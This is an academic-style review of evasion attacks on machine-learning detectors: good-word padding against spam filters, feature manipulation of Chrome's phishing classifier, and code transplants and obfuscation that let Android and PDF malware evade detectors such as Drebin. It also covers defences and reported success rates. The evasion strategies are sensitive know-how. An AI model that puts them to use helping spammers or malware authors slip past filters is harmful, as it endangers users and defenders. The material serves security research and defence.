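An attacker who knows the feature space can calculate which features would have to change for a malicious program to evade the detector. Building a program with those features is harder because the feature mapping usually has no inverse. Many programs can share the same feature vector, and some feature vectors match no program. Pierazzi and colleagues call this difficulty the inverse feature-mapping problem.

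Attacks that only add features can also leave open how to make those changes in a real file. *Learning to Look Benign* (2026) describes an attack that adds entries to the list of functions that a Windows program imports. Its threat model allows only additions, and the attack adds at most k entries, choosing those that its model scores highest. The paper notes that MalGAN, an earlier attack that also only added features, did not demonstrate how to make the corresponding changes to a real Windows file.

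Pierazzi and colleagues prove that an attack on a real object can exist only if there is an attack in feature space that respects the limits implied by the real constraints. They also prove that the converse holds if the attacker knows real changes that produce every allowed change in the features. That condition is plausible for a digital image, where the attacker can set each pixel independently, but rarely for a program.

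The first result lets a defender rule out real attacks by analyzing features alone, but only if the assumed limits allow every feature change that a real input change can cause. A proof that the averaged filter withstands any increase in its features would not cover the attack that adds three neutral words, because that attack reduces the original words' shares.

### Four constraints on a real attack

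To describe which real objects an attacker may submit, Pierazzi and colleagues specify four constraints.

*Available transformations* are the changes the attacker can make, such as adding but not removing. *Preserved semantics* means that the changed object must still do what it did before, in the respects that matter to the attacker. No general procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent, so Pierazzi and colleagues require the original and altered programs to give the same results on a set of tests, which may miss some differences. *Plausibility* means that the object looks genuine to a person inspecting it. This is often hard to check automatically, and researchers have relied on user studies with experts. *Robustness to preprocessing* means that the attack still works after any cleaning the defender applies before classification, such as compressing an image, filtering noise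 from a recording or stripping unused code from a program.

The padded spam message meets the first two constraints if the spammer is allowed to add words and the offer stays readable. Its plausibility depends on who reads it, and it is robust to preprocessing if the mail system doesn't strip out the padding first.

An addition can preserve semantics and still fail if the defender can recognise it and remove it during preprocessing. Pierazzi and colleagues cite an earlier attack on Android detectors that added entries to an app's manifest, the file that declares its permissions and components. The malware kept working, but a defender could detect and remove permissions that the code never used. The averaged spam filter could likewise discard words of weight zero before averaging, which would return the score to 0.93.

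In an extended version of the paper, Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues (2025) replace robustness to preprocessing with "absent artifacts" in the list. McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) keep the original four in *REPLICANT*, a study of attacks on Android malware detectors. They also distinguish the attacker's capability set, meaning the available changes that satisfy the constraints, from the strategy for choosing among them. If a new attack has both a new strategy and a larger capability set, a higher evasion rate doesn't show which of them helped. McFadden and colleagues therefore allow the same set of changes in every attack they compare.

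### Side-effect features

Satisfying the constraints often changes features that the attacker didn't intend to change. Suppose an attacker wants a program to contain a particular function call because the detector associates it with harmless software. The call needs valid parameters, and the program may have to import other code before it can run. If δ is the change in features that the attacker wanted, the real program ends up with the features

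φ(x′) = φ(x) + δ + η,

where η is the side-effect feature vector, meaning all the changes that came about only because the object had to satisfy the constraints. Pierazzi and colleagues note that these can either raise or lower the score. The attacker generally cannot compute them in advance, and adding the same piece of code to two programs can produce different side effects.

In the spam example, five stray business words might look odd, so the spammer writes sentences around them. If the spammer has to use the word "download", which has a weight of 0.3, the score rises from 0.9 to 1.2 and the filter flags the message. If the spammer had first lowered the score to 0.5, the same word would have raised it only to 0.8, and the message would have passed. Side effects give an attacker another reason to push the score well below the threshold.

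Side effects also affect how a feature-space result carries over to real objects. If the attacker first finds the lowest score that the feature constraints allow, the real object can match that score but cannot go below it. If the attacker stops just below the threshold, side effects may raise or lower the real object's score, so some planned attacks fail and others do better than expected.

Pierazzi and colleagues designed their attack around these problems. They cut working pieces of code out of harmless Android apps, along with whatever the pieces need to function, and inserted them into malware. They only added code, to avoid interfering with the malicious function. For a detector that records whether each feature is present, such side effects are just more additions, and Herzog and colleagues include them in the set of features that a transplanted piece brings. For a detector that uses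 shares or averages, the same transplant can lower the values of features that belong to the original malware.

### The argument for additions

These definitions make it possible to state an argument that much of the research on evasion relies on, often without spelling it out:

1. The payload survives additions.
2. Additions are cheap for the attacker.
3. Harmless content lowers the detector's score.
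4. Therefore, an attacker who can only add content can still evade the detector.

The usual argument for the first premise compares addition with deletion. McFadden and colleagues explain that changing a feature from 1 to 0 may mean removing something the malware needs, while changing one from 0 to 1 means adding new code and leaving the old code alone. But additions aren't always safe. Their system has to exclude code that would conflict with the program being modified, and adding "Never" to the front of a fraudulent message reverses what it asks for.

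In support of the second premise, Gimenez and colleagues observe that an attacker can alter almost any feature used in static malware analysis, which examines a program without running it, by bloating the file. However, how much padding harms an attack depends on the attacker's aims. Padding that doesn't harm an advertisement would ruin a short message meant to look as if it came from a colleague.

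The third premise depends on how the detector combines evidence. Herzog and colleagues show that linear detectors, and simple neural networks that use the same present-or-absent features, first add up a learned number or list of numbers for each feature in the input. In that sum, harmless features can cancel malicious evidence that is still in the input. In the averaged filter, dilution can have the same effect without negative weights.

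Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion also requires that the harmless content lower the score far enough before the attacker's budget runs out. Lowd and Meek call the distance between a linear classifier's score and its threshold the gap. The original spam message has a gap of 2.8 − 1.0 = 1.8, and the five business words lower its score by 1.9, which is enough. If the filter limited the total credit for harmless words to 1.5, each word would still lower the score until the limit was reached, but the score could not fall below 1.3, which is still above the threshold. The third premise therefore has to mean that additions within the attacker's budget can close the gap.

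The argument also doesn't imply that additions are the attacker's best option, or that stopping them is enough. If the defender sets the five negative weights in the summing filter to zero, the third premise is false and padding never works, but replacing "pills" with "tablets" and deleting "discount" still lowers the score to 0.7.

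## Adding words to spam

Spammers were already padding their messages with harmless words when researchers began to study the practice in 2004. Padding leaves the spammer's offer intact, so the attack's success depends on how the filter scores the extra words. Most of the detailed experiments date from 2004 to 2008 and tested filters that give each word its own weight. Their results reflect the mail and filters of that time.

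### Choosing the words

Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), measured how many added words it took to get spam past two kinds of filter. They trained both filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled as spam or legitimate, and tested them on 10,000 messages that other users received in early May 2004.

Like the invented filter with eight words, both score a message by adding up weights, most of them for words. In a naive Bayes filter, the presence of word w contributes

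log [P(w | spam) ÷ P(w | legitimate)],

which is negative if the word is more common in legitimate mail. A maximum entropy filter, also known as logistic regression, chooses all its weights together so that they predict the training labels as well as possible.

The researchers fixed the false positive rate at 10%, which is far too high for a working mail service, although some of the false positives came from users who had mislabelled their mail. When they briefly tried 5%, the filters were easier to evade. This makes sense because a lower false positive rate requires a higher threshold, which is closer to the score of a typical spam message.

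They then rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam message scored 1 above the threshold. Adding words whose weights sum to −1 therefore gets half of the blocked spam past the filter. The table shows how many words this took.

| How the spammer chooses the words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a dictionary | No number is enough | No number is enough |
| Frequent in ordinary English | 898 to 1,920 | 845 to 2,110 |
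| Frequent in ordinary English but rare in spam | 112 to 257 | 149 to 735 |
| First helpful words found by querying the filter | 59 (3,083 queries) | 20 (4,262 queries) |
| Best words found by querying the filter | 29 (61,982 queries) | 9 (68,987 queries) |

Adding random words to spam raised its spam score because the average dictionary word had a positive weight. Spam already made up most email, and many spammers were padding it with random words, so the filters had learned to associate such words with spam. The assumption that harmless content lowers the score was therefore false for these words.

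Frequent English words lowered the score, but too slowly to be much use. The estimates in the table are extrapolated from average weights. All but one exceed the number of words on the spammer's list, so in those cases the spammer would run out of words before the median message passed.

Comparing ordinary English with spam worked much better, but the best source of words depended on the filter. Using words from 1987 Reuters news articles, a spammer needed to add 112 words against naive Bayes and 735 against maximum entropy. Using words from 1992 internet discussion groups, the spammer needed 257 against naive Bayes and 149 against maximum entropy. A spammer who didn't know which filter was in use would do best with a list based on spoken English, since adding at most 256 words from it was enough against either.

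A spammer who can send test messages and see the verdicts needs to add far fewer words. The simulated attacker first found a message that the filter only just flagged, and then checked which single words made the filter classify it as legitimate when added. A version that used more queries also ranked the words by strength. Whether the queries are worthwhile depends on how many people the spam would reach. Lowd and Meek consider 100,000 queries reasonable for a spammer who wants to get 10 million emails past a filter, but suggest that even 10,000 may be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts.

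### Why the more accurate filter fell to fewer words

At the same false positive rate, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes, but a spammer with query access needed only about a third as many words to evade it. The average negative weight was almost the same in both filters, but the strongest good word had a weight of −0.63 in the maximum entropy filter and −0.13 in naive Bayes. One word could therefore move the median message 63% of the way to the threshold in the maximum entropy filter, while naive Bayes required at least eight words to move it all the way.

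The maximum entropy filter is easier to evade than naive Bayes because of how it is trained. Naive Bayes computes each word's weight from that word's own frequencies. Maximum entropy training can increase a weight whenever that helps separate the training messages, limited only by a penalty on large weights. When Lowd and Meek strengthened the penalty, the spammer needed 60% to 100% more words, but the filter was still easier to evade than naive Bayes. They expected an even stronger penalty to reduce accuracy on ordinary mail.

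A spammer who could not query the filter usually missed the most extreme words, and naive Bayes was then somewhat easier to evade overall. So which of the two filters is easier to evade depends on what the attacker knows as well as on which changes are allowed.

### Results from other filters

In *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (2004), Wittel and Wu added between 10 and 400 words to one short advertisement for anti-spyware software. They made 1,000 variants for each number of added words and ran them through two filters, CRM114 and SpamBayes.

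CRM114 caught every variant. Common English words tended to raise its score, perhaps because they formed sequences that it associated with spam. SpamBayes, which can also return the verdict "unsure", passed 943 of the 1,000 variants with 100 common words and all of those with 200. Random dictionary words also worked, but less well. With 400 of them, 858 variants passed.

That success with random words conflicts with the Hotmail results and with an earlier test by John Graham-Cumming, in which only 0.04% of randomly padded messages got through. Wittel and Wu suggest that differences in training mail or scoring could explain the disagreement. In his review of these attacks, *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006), Graham-Cumming also reports the criticism that Wittel and Wu's messages had very little header information, which most such filters use heavily. The experiment shows that filters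 can react differently to the same padding, but with one base message and sparse headers, it doesn't give a general evasion rate for either filter.

The number of added words needed depends on whether an "unsure" verdict counts as evasion. Graham-Cumming writes that 50 common words were enough to get past SpamBayes, but with 50 words the filter rated 984 variants "unsure" and none "legitimate". The attack therefore succeeds at that number only if the mail program delivers uncertain messages as normal.

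Paul Graham, an early advocate of these filters, also argued in 2002 that good word attacks should fail in principle. He wrote that the most innocent words in a person's mail are the names of friends and terms from their work, which differ for each recipient and which spammers have no way to find out. The Hotmail experiment doesn't test this argument. Individual users had labelled too few messages to train personal filters, so the researchers trained shared filters on everyone's mail. With a shared filter, one word list works against every user.

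A filter that doesn't work with whole words can have the same weakness. Burago (2014), in *Automated Attacks on Compression-Based Classifiers*, attacked a filter that learns how likely each character is to follow the three before it. The filter has one such model for spam and one for legitimate mail, and it classifies each message by which model predicts its characters better. The attack appends characters more typical of legitimate mail until the filter classifies the message as legitimate.

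The attack succeeded on every spam message the filter had caught, and the median message grew by only 18%, compared with 70% when the appended text simply imitated legitimate mail. But the simulated attacker had the filter's training messages and could check the verdict as the text grew. The filter was also weaker than it might have been, since such filters work best with a memory of six to eight characters.

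### Adding words or replacing them

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, compared additions with edits by simulating a spammer who knew everything about a naive Bayes filter. In one scenario, the spammer could add up to 20 words, and in another, replace up to 20 words with synonyms from WordNet, a database of word meanings.

The test collection contained 481 spam messages, and the filter missed 94 of them before any attack. It missed all 481 when the spammer could add up to 20 words, and 477 when the limit was 200 added characters instead. When the spammer used synonyms, the filter missed 408.

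Adding words gave the spammer more choice than substituting synonyms, because any word in the vocabulary could be added, whereas most words have few synonyms. The comparison isn't exact, because the filter counted repeated words in the synonym scenario but recorded only whether each word was present in the addition scenario.

Dalvi and colleagues also built a filter that accounts for the attack. For each message, it estimates the probability that the spammer produced it by disguising a different one. This filter missed 93 messages in the addition scenario, about as many as the ordinary filter missed without an attack, and 164 in the synonym scenario. Adding words was the more effective attack, but it was also easier to counter.

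The defence assumed that the filter knew the spammer's costs and strategy, and that the spammer didn't know the filter had changed. Lowd and Meek call these assumptions unrealistic.

In *Exploiting Redundancy in Natural Language to Penetrate Bayesian Spam Filters* (2007), Karlberger, Bayler and colleagues tested synonym substitution on filters that people used. They chose substitution partly because blocks of added words had become a sign of spam. They automatically replaced suspicious words in 100 spam messages and disguised a few others by changing a letter. The number of messages missed rose from 25 to 56 for DSPAM, from 25 to 32 for SpamAssassin, and from 15 to 23 for Gmail.

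SpamAssassin held up better than DSPAM because words are only part of its evidence. It flagged a message at 5 points, and some messages received more than 10 points for a single link on a block list. The learned word score could subtract at most about 2.6 points. If nothing else lowered such a message's score, added text could not bring it below 7.4 points, because an attacker who can only add content has to leave the link in place.

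### Retraining the filter

When spammers overuse a good word, retraining the filter can remove the word's negative weight. Lowd and Meek tested retraining against spammers who had found 1,000 helpful words by querying the filter and added up to 100 of them to each message. Before retraining, the attack got 63% to 87% of blocked spam past the naive Bayes filter, depending on how the spammer had chosen the words, and more than 99% past the maximum entropy filter.

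They then retrained both filters with another 5,000 messages, in which the spam contained this padding. The retrained filters blocked about as much padded spam as the original filters had blocked unpadded spam, with differences of less than 1.5%. This test favoured the defender, because the spammer kept using the old word lists and the researchers chose how heavily to weight the new examples by looking at results on the test data.

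A spammer who keeps adapting is harder to deal with. Dalvi and colleagues simulated repeated rounds in which the spammer and the filter each responded to the other's last move. Words that the spammer had used heavily lost their negative weights, so the spammer dropped them, and in the next round they became useful again. The filter's performance kept alternating between two levels, but in every round it was much better than a plain naive Bayes filter's.

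### Judging a message in parts

Another reply is to stop the padding from offsetting the offer. Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, split each message into parts and treated it as spam if at least one part was spam. If pⱼ is the estimated probability that part j is spam, the probability for the whole message is

P(spam) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

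The message's score can never be lower than the highest pⱼ, so padding can't push it below the offer's score as long as the padding and the offer end up in different parts. Some malware detectors similarly keep only the highest score among a file's parts.

The researchers tested four ways of splitting a message. The simplest cut it in half, and the most robust sorted its words into three groups: typical of spam, neutral, and typical of legitimate mail. The other two compared the message with profiles of typical spam and typical legitimate mail. The table omits these two because they caught less of the spam in the padded test set than either of the first two. The researchers trained the filters on unpadded mail and added 500 good words to half of the spam in the test set. They set each threshold so that 90% of flagged messages were spam.

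| Filter | Share of spam caught, no padding | Share caught, half of spam padded |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 98.4% | 50.0% |
| Support vector machine | 98.4% | 53.1% |
| Logistic regression | 98.6% | 56.7% |
| Message cut in half | 97.2% | 67.3% |
| Words sorted into three groups | 96.3% | 92.7% |

Only half of the spam carried padding, so a figure of 50% suggests that nearly all the padded messages passed. The attack achieved this even though only about 10% of the added words were among the 500 features the filters used.

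Cutting a message in half relies on the padding staying at one end. When the spammer scattered good words throughout the message, the share of spam caught by this method fell from 67.3% to 50.6%. Sorting words by type doesn't depend on position, but a spammer who knew the training data and the chosen features could still get more spam through. Adding every useful word to every spam message reduced the share caught to 74%, and more than a fifth of the messages the filter flagged were legitimate. Logistic regression caught only 6% under the same attack. Jorgensen and colleagues consider all the filters defeated in this extreme case.

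They also tried discarding the neutral and legitimate words. Adding good words then had no effect, but the filter caught at most 76% of spam. Much of its accuracy on ordinary mail had come from the same evidence of legitimacy that the attack exploits.

### Phishing pages and newer filters

A phishing page imitates a trusted site to steal passwords or payment details. In *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion* (2016), Liang, Su and colleagues studied the filter that Google's Chrome browser used to recognise new phishing pages. Because the filter ran on users' own computers, an attacker could reverse-engineer it. The researchers extracted all 2,130 scoring rules with their weights and worked out the full meaning of 84.8% of them.

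The filter was a logistic regression model that combined evidence from a page's address, structure and text. Some rules had negative weights because they described features of legitimate pages. If the final score was below 0.5, the browser treated the page as legitimate and didn't request a check from Google's servers.

The researchers altered 100 real phishing pages by inserting good features and removing bad ones, and all 100 evaded the filter. Because they made both kinds of change, the result doesn't show how well insertion works by itself. It also applies only to this filter, since Chrome separately blocked pages whose addresses were already on its blacklist.

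Additions can be especially easy to make in web pages, because the source code can contain text that the visitor never sees. CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* describes a 2021 contest in which contestants could change the source code of 10 phishing sites as long as a browser still displayed them identically. This rule allowed deletions and edits in the code but no visible additions. Contestants had to get each site past seven models, and the organisers' own tests showed that a perfect score was possible after a few days of intense work.

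Google later added a neural network that classifies an image of the page, so hidden text can't affect its result. In *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles*, Miao, Feng and colleagues (2023) report that visibly altered pages still bypassed this classifier completely while remaining visually useful for phishing.

Recent spam research has moved to filters built on neural networks. *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025) tested filters based on BERT and GPT-2, two early language models. On one collection of email, the BERT filter missed 1.2% of spam at a false positive rate of about 1%. The attack inserted selected words, or sentences built from them. Sentences worked slightly better than loose words, and both became gradually less effective the later they were inserted in the email.

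*A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) reports tests of word deletion and replacement on several neural filters. Replacing a suspicious word with a token the model didn't recognise disrupted classification more than deleting it. Both changes can remove part of the sales pitch, so a drop in accuracy doesn't show that the altered messages would still sell anything. These two papers tested research filters, and their results don't give an evasion rate for current mail services.

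### What the padding costs with human readers

The experiments with added text measure how many words, characters or queries an attack uses, but a spammer also loses money if readers give up on the message. Padding does less harm to the offer than automatic synonyms do, because it leaves the original wording unchanged. The system that Karlberger and colleagues built sometimes replaced "go" with "locomote", and it turned "weight loss results" into "weight passing results". Padding could still put off a wary reader, since the appended text in many of Burago's examples makes no sense.

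Lowd and Meek point out that a spammer could make the padding look more natural by using ordinary paragraphs found online that contain the good words, or by having a language model write sentences around them. Both methods add more text, which can have unintended effects on the score.

Putting the added words at the end of a message lets the reader see the offer first, but it may not be the best way to evade the filter, because some filters never process the end. The compression-based filter that Jorgensen and colleagues tested read only the first 2,500 bytes of each message by default. When they raised the limit to 10,000 bytes, the filter processed more of the added words, and the share of spam it caught under attack fell to 63%. Against a filter with a short limit, or one like the BERT and GPT-2 filters, the spammer would do better to put the added words near the beginning, although the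 reader then has to get past them to reach the offer.

How much of this cost the spammer can accept depends on how much spam the filter blocks. Let p be the share of messages delivered without padding, q the share delivered with it, and r the share of potential buyers whom the padding puts off. If the extra text costs nothing to send, padding pays when

q(1 − r) > p.

Suppose a filter blocks 95% of a spammer's messages, and padding gets half of the blocked ones through. The share that gets through rises from p = 0.05 to q = 0.525, so the spammer gains unless the padding puts off more than about 90% of buyers. If retraining brings q back down to 0.05, padding that puts off even one buyer in a hundred leaves the spammer worse off than sending the messages unpadded.

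## Adding content to malware, and what deletion and rewriting contribute

A malware author who alters a program has to run it to find out whether it still works, whereas a spammer can check that an offer is still readable by reading it. Removing code can break a program, and some attackers lack the source code, so many researchers have studied attackers who only add content, assuming that untouched code will keep working. Experiments on PDF files and Android apps show that additions often get malware past a detector, but the evidence that the malware still works afterwards is weaker.

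### Harmless keywords in PDF files

In the PDF experiment by Biggio and colleagues, adding 5 to 10 keywords was enough to get almost any malicious file past a linear detector. The researchers used 500 malicious and 500 harmless files, and averaged their results over five random splits into training and test halves.

So few additions were enough because a linear detector gives each keyword a fixed weight, which makes the same keyword the best one to add at every step. In most cases it was "/Linearized", which occurs mainly in legitimate files. The attack moved on to the next keyword only when the count reached 100, the highest value the detector recorded. The budget never exceeded 50 additions, so a file that started with 50 or fewer copies received more copies of only that keyword. If the detector had recorded only whether each keyword was present, it would have ignored every copy after the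 first, and the attacker would have had to add different keywords.

A support vector machine with an RBF kernel, which has a curved decision boundary, was harder to evade than the linear detector. As with the neural networks, attacks on it succeeded more often when the search also imitated legitimate files. Biggio and colleagues note that this imitation is difficult for an attacker who can only add content, because the attacker cannot lower the count of a keyword that appears more often in the malicious file than in legitimate ones. An attacker who could also delete content would not have this difficulty.

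Biggio and colleagues altered keyword counts but did not run any altered PDF. They argue that producing a file with the desired counts is straightforward, but acknowledge that added content can unintentionally affect other features. Their results show that the detectors were weak against additions, while the claim that the payload survives is based on their knowledge of the PDF format.

*Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a survey of attacks on PDF detectors, presents its principles as guidelines for malware detection in general. Adding content to Android apps is harder than adding it to PDFs, because the addition is often program code that has to fit into the rest of the app.

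### Transplanted code in Android apps

Many of the Android experiments attack Drebin, a detector from 2014 that inspects an app without running it and is light enough to work on a phone. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, describe how it works. Drebin searches the app's manifest and compiled code for strings such as permissions, network addresses and the names of sensitive functions. Each string is a feature with the value 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent. The detector then computes

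f(x) = w·x + b,

where w holds the learned weights and b is a constant, and it flags the app if f(x) is 0 or more. As in the spam filter with eight words, an added string lowers the score only if its weight is negative.

Demontis and colleagues also proposed a hardened version of Drebin, which later studies call SecSVM. It limits the size of each weight, so no single feature can move the score very far. This addresses the weakness that made the maximum entropy spam filter easy to evade with a few strong words.

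Early attacks on Android detectors changed feature values without producing an app. Pierazzi and colleagues produced real apps by transplanting code into them and making sure it never ran. A detector that reads the app without running it still finds the harmless strings in that code.

### Evasion with few attempts

REPLICANT, McFadden and colleagues' attack, uses the same kind of transplant but chooses the pieces differently. A program trained by trial and error on a substitute detector decides at each step whether to add another piece of harmless code or submit the app to the target detector, which returns only a verdict of malicious or benign. It may submit each app up to 20 times.

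McFadden and colleagues tested seven types of detector with three feature sets, and trained each substitute and target on data from one of two years. This gave 1,764 combinations of substitute and target. In the 42 "matched" combinations, the two shared a design, a feature set and a training year, but had different training examples. The researchers gave several earlier methods the same attacker knowledge. They also gave them the same supply of harmless code, except for AdvDroidZero, which used a smaller selection because it performed worse with the full one.

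| Attack | How it chooses additions | Evasion rate, matched | Evasion rate, all combinations | Average submissions per app, all combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | Learned policy | 96.6% | 78.8% | 7.4 |
| Pierazzi and colleagues | Largest effect on the substitute's score first | 77.7% | 65.2% | 9.3 |
| AdvDroidZero | Tree search guided by the substitute's score | 61.5% | 61.5% | 10.6 |
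| EvadeDroid | Random, keeping what lowers the substitute's score | 69.7% | 56.6% | 11.7 |
| Random choice | Any piece that fits | 62.6% | 59.4% | 10.4 |

Even an attacker who chose pieces at random evaded detection about 60% of the time. In the Hotmail experiment, by contrast, adding random dictionary words made spam look more like spam. The results probably differ because the Android pieces all came from harmless apps, which makes them more like sentences copied from legitimate mail than words from a dictionary.

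DRMD, a type of detector that also learns by trial and error, looked robust against most of these attacks. In the matched setting, it let through only 16.8% of apps under random additions and 25.2% under the method of Pierazzi and colleagues. REPLICANT got 90.2% past it with the same harmless code. DRMD had looked robust because the earlier attacks searched poorly, as had the neural networks in the PDF experiment.

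The rates in the table apply only to malware that every detector caught before the attack. Malware changes quickly, and detectors trained on apps from 2021 missed an average of 63.8% of unmodified malware from 2022. This favours the test set attack, which submits samples without changing them.

The result also depends on what counts as malware. The main experiment counted an app as malware if it was flagged by at least two of the roughly 70 antivirus engines on VirusTotal, a file-scanning service. When McFadden and colleagues required four engines, the detectors missed fewer unmodified samples (46.9% for the same years), but REPLICANT's evasion rate rose to 94.1%. They attribute part of the rise to better substitutes, since the attacker's training data had also improved.

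All these figures come from calculations on features. McFadden and colleagues worked out in advance which features each piece of code would add. Because the attack only adds code, they inferred that the malware would keep working.

### Whether the altered apps still work

In *DroidBreaker*, Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) tested that inference by running altered apps. They argue that earlier studies overestimated their success because they often checked only that an app installed and started. Malware often runs in the background, so an app can open normally even after its malicious part has stopped working.

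Their own test ran the original and altered apps on a real phone for four minutes each while a program operated the screen. The test recorded fatal errors and calls to Android functions that matter for security, such as those for storage and networking. An altered app passed if it ran without fatal errors, did not execute the injected calls, and called every monitored function that the original had called.

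The table shows results for three earlier attacks and for DroidBreaker, which Scano and colleagues developed. ADE is an earlier attack that both adds and obfuscates content. The researchers couldn't get it to produce any apps, so they tested samples its developers had published.

| Attack | Changes | Passed basic checks, including installation | Ran without errors | Matched the original's behaviour |
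|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pierazzi and colleagues, original code | Additions | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| The same, after one repair | Additions | 100 of 100 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| The same, after two repairs | Additions | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| AdvDroidZero | Additions | 66 of 100 | 42 of 50 | 28 of 50 |
| ADE | Additions and obfuscation | 100 of 100 | 20 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| DroidBreaker | Additions and obfuscation | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |

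The paper's text gives 38 passing apps instead of 32 for the twice-repaired attack. Either way, at least 12 of the 50 apps failed the test even though the attack had only added code.

Most of the failures before the second repair came from the transplanted code. It depended on other code, and the tool that copied it also brought along supporting files that Android rejected when the app started. Added code can therefore stop an app from running even if the original malicious code is intact. After the second repair, every tested app ran, but some no longer made all the calls that the original had made. Scano and colleagues attribute the missing calls to the conditions that the attack inserts to keep the new code from running, because those conditions can still affect the rest of the app.

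Scano and colleagues found that the attack depended heavily on particular versions of several Android tools, and they had to try several configurations even after contacting its developers. Some of the failures may come from running old research software years later, so these results don't prove that the apps from 2020 never worked. The result of 32 of 50 is fairer to the method than the results of zero, because it describes the attack after repairs that any determined user would need to make.

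The test can also reject an app that works. In two of DroidBreaker's four white-box failures, the monitoring tool could not reconstruct the full list of calls. The other two apps had protection against tampering, and broke even when the researchers unpacked and rebuilt them unchanged. An attacker who has only the finished app therefore risks breaking it just by unpacking and rebuilding it to add something, a step that someone with the source code could avoid.

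Passing the test also doesn't guarantee that the payload works. Malware that waits for a command from a remote server might do nothing harmful in four minutes, either before or after the change. The two versions would then match even if the attack had broken the malicious part.

On this evidence, it is reasonable to hypothesize that the payload survives a particular way of adding content, but researchers have to test each one, because only adding code doesn't guarantee survival. If REPLICANT's altered apps failed as often as those of the repaired transplant attack, its 78.8% would fall to about 50%. This is only an illustration, since REPLICANT may insert different amounts of code, but it shows how much the figure depends on the payload surviving, which McFadden and colleagues assumed.

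### Hiding content without removing it

Obfuscation can change a suspicious feature in Drebin from 1 (present) to 0 (absent) without deleting anything the malware needs. DroidBreaker can rename an app's components, encrypt web addresses and make calls indirectly, so that a detector analyzing the code no longer finds the original strings, but the app still works as before.

Obfuscation can have side effects too. Scano and colleagues describe each available change by how it alters the features: +1 for a feature it adds, −1 for one it hides and 0 for one it leaves alone. These values form a matrix E with one column for each change. If t lists which changes the attacker applies, the new features are

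x′ = x + Π(Et),

where Π keeps the values possible, for example by recording 1 when two changes add the same string. For a linear detector, the entries of w·E then give the effect of each change on the score, as long as this correction doesn't come into play.

In one of their examples, the attacker can make only one of two changes. The first lowers the score by 0.5. The second hides a feature with a larger weight, but it also adds a feature that raises the score by the same amount. The net effects on the score are w·E = (−0.5, 0), so the attacker should choose the first.

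Pierazzi and colleagues had considered it generally infeasible to predict such side effects. Scano and colleagues show that it is possible for Drebin if the changes are small, because matching strings is enough to tell which features each change adds or hides. Predictions for transplants were far too low. The repaired attack was predicted to change an average of 5.0 features to evade Drebin, but it changed 20.7 once the tool had brought in the supporting code.

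More thorough rewriting can encrypt malware's code so that it is decrypted only when it runs, which leaves a detector like Drebin with little to read. Demontis and colleagues excluded this from their threat model. They argue that such malware tends to leave traces, such as routines that load hidden code, and that a defender who finds these should run the app and watch what it does. This is sensible if the defender has a second detector that runs suspicious apps, but it would not help a phone protected by Drebin alone, because Drebin never runs the app.

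They did include partial obfuscation, using DexGuard to represent an attacker who knew nothing about Drebin. DexGuard is a commercial tool that developers of legitimate apps use to make their code harder to copy. They report that their hardened detector is somewhat robust to it. But an attacker who obfuscates without knowing the target may hide features that the detector barely uses, so this result isn't evidence that the detector would resist DroidBreaker, which selects its changes by their effect on the target.

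### Additions and mixed changes against the same detectors

If the attacker knows everything about the detector, obfuscation doesn't raise the evasion rate. Scano and colleagues attacked Drebin and SecSVM with 100 apps that the detectors had flagged. The repaired addition-only attack and DroidBreaker each evaded both detectors every time.

| Average per altered app | Additions only (Pierazzi and colleagues, repaired) | Additions and obfuscation (DroidBreaker) |
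|---|---|---|
| Features changed to evade Drebin | 20.7 | 1.0 |
| Features changed to evade SecSVM | 26.6 | 6.2 |
| Components changed in the app | 913.5 | 8.6 |
| Increase in file size | 23.87% | 0.17% |

The mixed attack needs far fewer changes, and more of its apps pass the behaviour test. If the test results apply to all the evading apps, about 64% of the addition-only apps both evade the detector and still work, compared with 92% of DroidBreaker's.

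The table also shows that limiting the weights, as SecSVM does, raised the number of features DroidBreaker had to change from about one to about six. That would stop an attacker who could change only three, but nothing in these experiments suggests that real malware authors are so limited.

In a second experiment, the attacker could only submit apps and see the detector's score, up to 40 times per app. Scano and colleagues compared DroidBreaker with AdvDroidZero, which only injects content. To estimate how many evading apps still worked, they multiplied each evasion rate by the share of that attack's apps that had passed the behaviour test. The detector APIGraph groups functions with similar purposes, and MaMaDroid models how likely one kind of function call is to follow another.

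| Detector and year of test apps | AdvDroidZero: evaded | Evaded and worked (estimate) | DroidBreaker: evaded | Evaded and worked (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, 2018 | 84% | 48% | 94% | 86% |
| SecSVM, 2018 | 89% | 51% | 96% | 88% |
| APIGraph, 2018 | 70% | 40% | 95% | 87% |
| MaMaDroid, 2018 | 93% | 53% | 100% | 92% |
| Drebin, 2020–2022 | 31% | 18% | 96% | 88% |
| SecSVM, 2020–2022 | 33% | 19% | 95% | 87% |
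| APIGraph, 2020–2022 | 30% | 17% | 85% | 78% |

Additions alone worked well on the 2018 apps but poorly on the newer ones, while the mixed attack succeeded on both. SecSVM offered no more protection than Drebin on the 2018 apps, probably because both attackers could make hundreds of changes.

The estimates of working apps assume that an app's chance of breaking is unrelated to its chance of evading detection. They would be too high if the apps that needed the most added code were also the most likely to break. They may also be too high for AdvDroidZero because its later test seems to have left out most of the apps that had failed the installation check. Only 66 of its 100 apps passed that check, yet 42 of the 50 apps in the later test ran without errors.

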